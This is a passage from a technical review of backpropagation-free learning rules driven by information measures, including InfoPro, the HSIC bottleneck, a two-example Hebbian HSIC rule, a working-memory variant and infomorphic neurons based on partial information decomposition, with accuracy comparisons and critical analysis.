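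NDFA also sends the network's error through the local readout, whereas a local classifier sends its own error. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, NDFA reached 78.6% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the combined local loss of Nøkland and Eidnes and 81.4% for backpropagation. NDFA's advantage over the local loss suggests that using the network's error improves accuracy, although the two methods differ in other ways and Lin and colleagues did not tune the settings for the local loss.

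*Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (2021) proposes a different remedy. It attributes the weakness of local training to "information collapse", in which early modules discard information about the label that doesn't help their own classifiers. Early layers trained with backpropagation cannot extract all the relevant information either, but the paper hypothesises that they keep more of the input, including parts irrelevant to the task. Its loss, InfoPro, therefore rewards each module for retaining information about the input while gradually discarding what is irrelevant. Because this loss is hard to compute exactly, the method minimises an upper bound on it.

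If a layer keeps its inputs distinct, the label information survives a collapse, but later layers can no longer extract it. A layer that merges inputs can lose the information itself. Belilovsky and colleagues therefore avoided pooling, which merges neighbouring activities, and shrank the image with a reversible operation instead.

InfoPro rewards a high I(X;T), while the information bottleneck penalises it. The two objectives suit different layers. An encoder that feeds the final readout can discard everything except the label without loss, but if an early layer does the same, the later layers have no information left to correct its mistakes.

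## Learning rules designed to raise an information measure

InfoPro is one of several rules whose designers started with an information measure and derived the weight changes from it. Nearly all of these rules follow the gradient of a local objective, a quantity defined for one layer or neuron. It is less clear whether information is the reason they work. The ones that come closest to backpropagation seem to work by grouping inputs by label.

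### Infomax and its descendants

Ralph Linsker proposed the infomax principle in 1988: a layer should preserve as much information about its input as its limitations allow. The principle doesn't involve labels, and the features it favours depend on the noise. Suppose the input has two independent, normally distributed components with variances of 4 and 1. The layer has two linear units with weight vectors of length 1, and each unit adds noise of variance n. If each unit copies a different component, the layer carries ½ log₂(1 + 4/n) + ½ log₂(1 + 1/n) bits. If both copy the stronger component, it carries ½ log₂(1 + 8/n) bits. Copying different components is better when n = 0.1 (4.4 bits against 3.2), but copying the stronger one twice is better when n = 10 (0.42 bits against 0.31).

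In 1992, Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton proposed maximising the mutual information between the outputs of two modules. The modules receive neighbouring patches of an image, so for their outputs to agree, they have to extract something the patches share, such as the depth of a surface. Each module's output acts as the teaching signal for the other.

In the 1990s, Jim Kay and William Phillips developed coherent infomax, a version for single neurons. Each neuron has receptive inputs, which carry the data, and contextual inputs, which indicate what matters. It learns to transmit the information that the two kinds of input share. If the context is the label, the neuron learns to transmit information about the label.

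*Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) applies infomax directly to labels. It defines a coding cost, I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), which is the label information in the input minus the label information in the hidden layer. This cost is never negative, and minimising it maximises the label information in the hidden layer, regardless of the readout. But if the encoder is deterministic and maps different inputs to different hidden states, the cost is already zero before training.

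### Measuring dependence by comparing similarities

Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (2020), in *The HSIC Bottleneck*, replaced mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is easier to estimate and has a useful gradient. HSIC relies on kernels, functions that score how similar two examples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(t, t′) = exp(−|t − t′|² / 2σ²)

The score is 1 for identical activities and falls towards zero as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls.

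HSIC(Y,T) uses two similarity scores for each pair of examples, one for their labels and one for their activities. Centring each set of scores makes every example's average score zero. HSIC is the average product of the two centred scores. It is large when pairs with similar labels also have similar activities. With Gaussian kernels, it is zero only if T and Y are independent.

Suppose the classes are equally common and the label kernel depends only on whether two labels match. Then, apart from a constant factor,

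HSIC(Y,T) = S − D

Here S is the average similarity between activities with the same label, and D is the average similarity between activities with different labels. Raising HSIC(Y,T) therefore means grouping the activities by label.

HSIC is not measured in bits, and Ma and colleagues note that no one has established its exact relation to mutual information. The two can differ, as in the XOR problem. With T = (x₁, x₂) and label scores of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, HSIC is 0.19 at σ = 1. Adding the product unit x₁x₂ raises it to 0.25, although I(T;Y) stays at 1 bit. At σ = 3, HSIC rises from 0.010 to 0.090. With a very narrow kernel, both values approach 0.25 because the kernel then depends only on whether two activities are identical. HSIC can therefore reflect an improvement that mutual information does not, but only if the kernel has a suitable width.

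### The HSIC bottleneck

Ma and colleagues gave each layer the objective of minimising

HSIC(X,T) − γ HSIC(Y,T)

This is the information bottleneck objective with HSIC in place of mutual information. For each batch of examples, the algorithm computes a layer's activity, estimates both terms and moves that layer's weights down the gradient of the objective. It then does the same for the next layer. No error passes back between layers. Ma and colleagues used a normalised version of HSIC and set γ to 500, so the label term had far more weight than the input term.

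Ma and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. From many random starts, though not all, each class came to activate a different one of the last layer's ten units. The pairing of units with classes was arbitrary. In one run, images of 0 activated unit 7 and images of 1 activated unit 6. They only had to match units to classes to get a working classifier. With five hidden layers, its accuracy was comparable to that of a network trained by backpropagation. With 50, backpropagation did poorly but the HSIC rule still learned.

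Ma and colleagues also trained a convolutional network with five residual blocks, applying the objective to the output of each block and then adding a trained readout. It reached 98.8% accuracy on MNIST, 88.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 59.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.4%, 87.6% and 56.5% for backpropagation. But the comparison covered only the first epochs, and the CIFAR-10 baseline of 56.5% is weak, since other residual networks trained with backpropagation exceed 90%. They acknowledged that neither set of results was state of the art and that they had done little tuning.

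### A rule that compares two examples

The HSIC bottleneck requires a batch of activities at once, so a brain would have to remember them. Pogodin and Latham (2020), in *Kernelized information bottleneck leads to biologically plausible 3-factor Hebbian learning*, looked for a version that neurons could plausibly use. A Hebbian rule changes a weight according to the activities of the two units it connects. A three-factor rule multiplies that change by a third signal, which many synapses share.

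They made two changes to the objective. Estimating HSIC involves a term that combines three examples at a time. They approximated this term by the product of two overall averages, which a network can keep as running averages without storing past examples. They called the result "plausible HSIC", or pHSIC. It is the covariance, over pairs of examples, between the similarity scores for one variable and those for the other.

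They also removed the input from the objective. Computing HSIC(X,T) requires a kernel that measures similarity between inputs, but anyone who had a good measure of similarity between photographs would hardly need to train a classifier. They used pHSIC(T,T) instead, which is the variance of the activity scores. Each layer then minimises

pHSIC(T,T) − γ pHSIC(Y,T)

To turn this into a rule for a stream of data, they estimated the gradient from two examples, i and j, such as the current one and the one before. Write s for the activity of the layer below. For a layer of linear units with a Gaussian kernel, the update is

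ΔW = η M (tᵢ − tⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)ᵀ

M = (k(tᵢ,tⱼ)/σ²) × [2k°(tᵢ,tⱼ) − γ k°(yᵢ,yⱼ)]

The small circle means the average over all pairs has been subtracted. M is the third factor, a single number for the whole layer.

The effect of M is easiest to see by applying the new weights to the same two examples. The difference between their activities becomes

(tᵢ − tⱼ)(1 + ηM|sᵢ − sⱼ|²)

The activities move together if M is negative and apart if M is positive. For example, with two equally common classes, the label score could be 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. If σ = 1, γ = 2 and the average activity score is 0.5, then for two activities at a distance of 1, M is about −1.08 if the labels match and 1.34 if they don't. With η = 0.1 and a distance of 1 in the layer below, the gap between the activities shrinks by 11% if the labels match and grows by 13% if they don't.

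One number per layer is enough because each unit's own change in activity supplies the direction, whereas feedback alignment (FA) has to send each unit its own signal.

The rule also needs less label information than most others, because it uses only whether the two labels match. With ten equally common classes, learning whether a pair matches provides about 0.47 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for learning a label.

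The pull weakens quickly with distance because M contains the factor k(tᵢ,tⱼ). For two matching examples at a distance of 4, M is about −0.001. Pogodin and Latham also point out that distances between very long lists of activities are hard to interpret, so for wide layers they divided the units into groups and compared the variance of activity within each group. To keep the rule Hebbian, they divided each unit's activity by a power of its group's variance. Neuroscientists have observed a similar operation, called divisive normalisation, in the visual cortex.

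### How well the two-example rule works

Pogodin and Latham first trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units. The table gives average accuracy on test images. Kuzushiji-MNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Dataset | Backpropagation | Output layer only | Gaussian kernel | Gaussian kernel with grouping and normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 98.1% |
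| Fashion-MNIST | 90.2% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 88.8% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 93.4% | 71.2% | 80.2% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.0% | 39.2% | 41.4% | 46.4% |

On the three simpler datasets, the full rule came close to backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, it gained only about seven points over a network with untrained hidden layers, while backpropagation gained about 21.

They attributed the poor CIFAR-10 result to the network's size and turned to seven-layer convolutional networks. They also tested the cosine similarity kernel, which compares the directions of two activities, although they considered the resulting rule too complicated for neurons. All the networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) used divisive normalisation. AdamW is an optimiser that adapts each weight's step size.

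| Width and training method | Backpropagation | FA | Classifier at every layer | Cosine kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, SGD | 91.0% | 80.4% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 86.2% |
| Double, SGD | 90.9% | 80.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 90.4% |
| Standard, AdamW and batch normalisation | 94.1% | 82.4% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| Double, AdamW and batch normalisation | 94.3% | 81.6% | 92.1% | 91.9% | 91.0% |

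In the double-width network trained by plain SGD, the Gaussian rule was within half a point of backpropagation and almost ten points ahead of FA. AdamW and batch normalisation helped backpropagation more than the Gaussian rule, and the gap between the two widened to about three points.

These results also don't test the two-example update. To make the simulations practical, Pogodin and Latham computed the update from batches of 256 examples in the fully connected network and 128 in the convolutional ones. The results show that the objective works, but not that a network could optimise it by comparing only the current example with the previous one.

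Their figures date from 2020. They expected the rules to scale to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because other layer-by-layer methods had. Local training has since kept improving on large datasets, though with other objectives. InfoPro, for instance, was competitive with backpropagation on ImageNet in 2021, but it used backpropagation inside each module. The NDFA results on ImageNet, from 2026, came from readouts trained on the labels. The later rules described below, which use only a layer's or neuron's own information objective, have results only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

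### Adding a working memory

The two-example update performs much worse than the batch version. Daruwalla and Lipasti (2021) applied it to MNIST in an early version of their work, *Information Bottleneck-Based Hebbian Learning Rule Naturally Ties Working Memory and Synaptic Updates*, and found a clear loss of accuracy. With ten classes, only about one pair in ten has matching labels, so a rule with a very short memory mostly pushes activities apart.

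They therefore gave each layer a working memory of the last N examples. The rule returns to the original HSIC objective, including the input term, and compares the current example with each remembered one. Each weight change is the product of two factors. The first depends only on the current activities of the two units that the weight connects. The second is a sum over the remembered examples, each of which contributes a positive or negative amount depending on how similar its input and label are to the current ones.

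The exact gradient for a pair of examples has two parts, because the weights affect the activity for both examples. Daruwalla and Lipasti kept only the part for the current example, since the earlier activity is no longer available at the synapse. If examples arrive in random order, each member of a pair is equally likely to be the current one, so the two parts are equal on average as long as the weights change slowly. Dropping one part therefore halves the average update without changing its direction.

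The published version, Daruwalla and Lipasti (2024), simplifies the signal by comparing each example only with itself. After centring, this measures how unusual an example's input or label is among the remembered ones. The paper presents the simplified sum as an upper bound on HSIC, but with two examples and Y = X the sum is only half of HSIC. The simplification also loses most of the label information. If the memory contains two cats and two dogs, every label is equally unusual, so the labels cannot determine which activities should move together. The 2021 derivation avoids this problem by comparing labels pair by pair.

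In the 2024 experiments, the rule reached just over 91% on MNIST, within seven points of backpropagation. That isn't strong evidence of hidden-layer learning, since Pogodin and Latham reached 92.0% on MNIST by training only the output layer of a wider network. The CIFAR-10 result is more informative. The rule reached about 61% in a small convolutional network, compared with 39% for training only the last layer and roughly 80% for backpropagation. The memory held only eight examples for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10. Each doubling of the memory size increased accuracy by about the same amount.

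Daruwalla and Lipasti proposed that a separate network of recurrently connected neurons could act as the memory. When tested alone, a 2,000-neuron network of this kind learned to produce the required signal accurately. In the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they calculated the signal directly to save computing time, so they have not tested the memory network and the learning rule together on images.

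### A goal for each neuron

Coherent infomax asks a neuron to transmit what its receptive and contextual inputs agree on, but ordinary mutual information cannot fully express this goal. Let R and C be the neuron's weighted sums of receptive and contextual inputs, and let T be its output. Partial information decomposition (PID) divides the information that R and C together provide about T into four parts:

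- **Redundant:** available from either R or C.
- **Unique to R:** available only from R.
- **Unique to C:** available only from C.
- **Synergistic:** available only from R and C together.

Three equations connect these parts to ordinary mutual information. I(T;R) is the redundant part plus the part unique to R, I(T;C) is the redundant part plus the part unique to C, and I(T;R,C) is the sum of all four parts. These equations can't determine four unknowns, so PID needs a separate definition of redundancy. Kay and Phillips could use only the difference between redundancy and synergy.

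In *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues used PID to build neurons they call infomorphic. They define redundancy by how much the probability of the neuron's output changes when an observer learns only that at least one of R and C has its actual value, but not which. They chose this definition because it has a gradient.

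The definition doesn't always agree with the everyday meaning of the terms. The table applies it to three simple neurons, where R and C are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. All values are in bits.

| Neuron | Redundant | Unique to R | Unique to C | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and C are always equal, and T copies them | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R and C are independent, and T copies R | 0.415 | 0.585 | −0.415 | 0.415 |
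| R and C are independent, and T is their XOR | −0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

When the neuron copies R, C contains no information about the output, but the measure still gives a redundancy of 0.415 bits and offsets this with a negative value elsewhere. The names of the parts are therefore only a rough guide to what a neuron maximises.

Each neuron's goal is a weighted sum of the four parts and the randomness left in its output. Training works as follows:

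1. The neuron outputs 1 or −1 at random, with a probability that depends mainly on R and slightly on C.
2. After each batch, the algorithm sorts the values of R and C into bins and counts how often each combination occurs.
3. It combines these counts with the neuron's output probabilities to calculate the four parts and the goal.
4. It moves the neuron's weights up the gradient of the goal, treating the counts as fixed.

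In their supervised experiment, Makkeh and colleagues trained ten neurons on MNIST. Each neuron received the whole image as its receptive input. During training, it also received a context input indicating whether the image showed its assigned digit. The neurons were trained mainly to maximise redundancy, with small weights on the other three parts to prevent them from always giving the same output. The network reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Without the labels, the neurons have the same form as a linear classifier, so this network could not have beaten the best linear classifier.

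The same kind of neuron learned other tasks when given other goals. Eight neurons that maximised the information unique to their receptive input learned to encode eight independent bars in an image. A network of 100 neurons memorised 35 patterns, compared with 14 for a classical Hopfield network. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) extends this work on memory and reports that redundancy is also high in classical Hopfield networks but collapses when they exceed their capacity.

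### Infomorphic hidden layers

None of these supervised networks had a hidden layer. If every hidden neuron maximises the information that the image and the label share, many neurons will encode the same thing. *What should a neuron aim for?* (Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a third kind of input, from other neurons in the same layer. Each neuron's goal can then favour information that the image and the label share but the other neurons don't already provide.

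With three kinds of input, PID has 18 parts, so each goal has 19 weights, one for each part and one for the leftover randomness. Schneider and colleagues compared an intuitive goal, which used only the part just described, with an optimised one. For the optimised goal, they looked for the weights that gave the highest validation accuracy, running six searches of 1,000 trials each. With 100 hidden neurons, the intuitive goal reached 92.8% on MNIST and the optimised one 94.9%, about the same as backpropagation. They found that only four of the weights were critical.

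With 2,000 neurons, each limited to 100 connections within its layer, accuracy reached 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a network with 100 hidden neurons reached 42.5% with a goal optimised for that dataset, compared with 42.2% for backpropagation. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about larger networks, because 100 hidden neurons are too few for either method to do well.

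Schneider and colleagues also tried deeper networks, without optimising the goals again:

| Hidden layers | MNIST accuracy | Comparable single hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 800 and 200 neurons | 97.2% | about the same (1,000 neurons) |
| 600, 200 and 200 neurons | 97.1% | about the same (1,000 neurons) |
| 1,600 and 400 neurons | 97.7% | 97.5% (2,000 neurons) |

Extra layers therefore do no harm but have not yet helped much. MNIST is a poor test of depth because one hidden layer is enough to do well on it. Every hidden layer in these networks also received the label directly, so the experiments don't show that label information could reach lower layers through the layers above. In networks with one hidden layer, Schneider and colleagues did replace the label with feedback from the output layer. Accuracy fell when the hidden layer had 100 neurons but remained solid when it was larger.

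### Which gradient each rule follows

Ma and colleagues describe their method as deep learning without backpropagation. That is accurate, but it is not learning without a gradient. The table shows how each rule's updates relate to the gradient of its own objective:

| Rule | What each layer or neuron optimises | Relation to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | HSIC with the labels and the input | Exact gradient for each batch |
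| Pogodin and Latham | pHSIC with the labels and between activities | Exact for each batch, and a noisy estimate with two examples |
| Daruwalla and Lipasti (2021) | HSIC with the labels and the input | Noisy estimate that omits the part for past activities |
| Makkeh and colleagues, and Schneider and colleagues | A weighted sum of PID parts | Approximate gradient that treats the bin counts as fixed |

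The infomorphic rule is the furthest from an exact gradient. Its update treats the bin counts as fixed, even though changing a neuron's weights also moves examples from one bin to another. Schneider and colleagues admit that they have no strong theoretical argument for this. They justify it by the fact that the goals increase during training and the networks perform well.

None of these rules follows the gradient of the network's loss in the hidden layers. For the layer-by-layer HSIC rules, the combined update of all the layers isn't the gradient of any other function either. If it were, the cross-derivatives for any two weights would be equal. They generally differ for a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight, because the second layer's update depends on the first layer's weights, which determine its input, while the first layer's update doesn't depend on the second layer's weights.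 These networks can still converge, because the first layer climbs an objective that depends only on its own weights, and once it has settled, the next layer has a stable input to learn from.

When hidden layers are trained in this way, each layer follows a gradient, at least approximately, but the network as a whole does not.

### Information or grouping by label

The success of the HSIC rules is weak evidence that maximising mutual information makes hidden layers useful. In the deterministic networks that Ma and colleagues and Pogodin and Latham used, I(T;Y) cannot rise in any layer that keeps its inputs distinct. The rules instead raise S − D, the average similarity between activities for inputs with the same label minus the average for inputs with different labels.

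The connection between Pogodin and Latham's objective and grouping is exact at γ = 2, the value that worked best in their fully connected network. Let K be the activity score for a pair of examples and L the label score, each with its average over all pairs subtracted. The objective is the average of K² − 2KL, which equals the average of (K − L)² minus the average of L². The last term depends only on the data, so minimising the objective means matching the table of activity similarities to the table of label similarities as closely as possible in the least-squares sense.

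This is a form of similarity matching, which Nøkland and Eidnes used in 2019 without deriving it from an information measure. Pogodin and Latham note the connection. Their cosine kernel, which is closest to the 2019 loss, did better than the Gaussian kernel in every convolutional network they tested.

The part of the objective that comes from the information bottleneck has less support. Pogodin and Latham report that the original formulation, which penalises dependence on the input, performed much worse than theirs, though they give no figures. Using exact HSIC instead of their approximation did not improve performance. If the rules worked because they compress the input, replacing the compression term should have made them perform worse.

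Networks trained with HSIC give each class an arbitrary code, such as unit 7 for images of 0, and Daruwalla and Lipasti found in 2021 that each digit received its own pattern of activity. Mutual information also does not depend on which code represents which class, so an objective based on it could produce the same result, and this apparent sign of grouping does not settle the question.

Grouping also raises usable information, and in a layer with noisy or rounded activities it can raise I(T;Y) itself. It is therefore reasonable to describe these rules as maximising information if "information" means what a readout can use. That description gives no reason to expect these objectives to work better than others that raise usable information, such as the loss of a local classifier. In Pogodin and Latham's tests, a trained classifier at every layer was at least as accurate as either kernel.

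Infomorphic neurons provide a better test of information itself because their outputs are random and binary, so the information they carry can change. Maximising this information also differs from separating every class. With ten equally common digits, a neuron that reliably fires for only one digit carries 0.47 bits about the label, while one that reliably fires for five carries 1 bit. A neuron that maximises label information should therefore respond identically to several digits, which other neurons must tell apart.

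The optimised goals are weaker evidence because Schneider and colleagues chose the goals' weights for accuracy, and a goal with 19 adjustable weights could succeed for reasons that have little to do with information. But the intuitive goal, which they chose in advance, reached 92.8% on MNIST, and the search added only about two percentage points. Among these rules, this result is the clearest case of a hidden layer learning from a goal stated in terms of information, although it comes from a layer of 100 neurons on an easy task.
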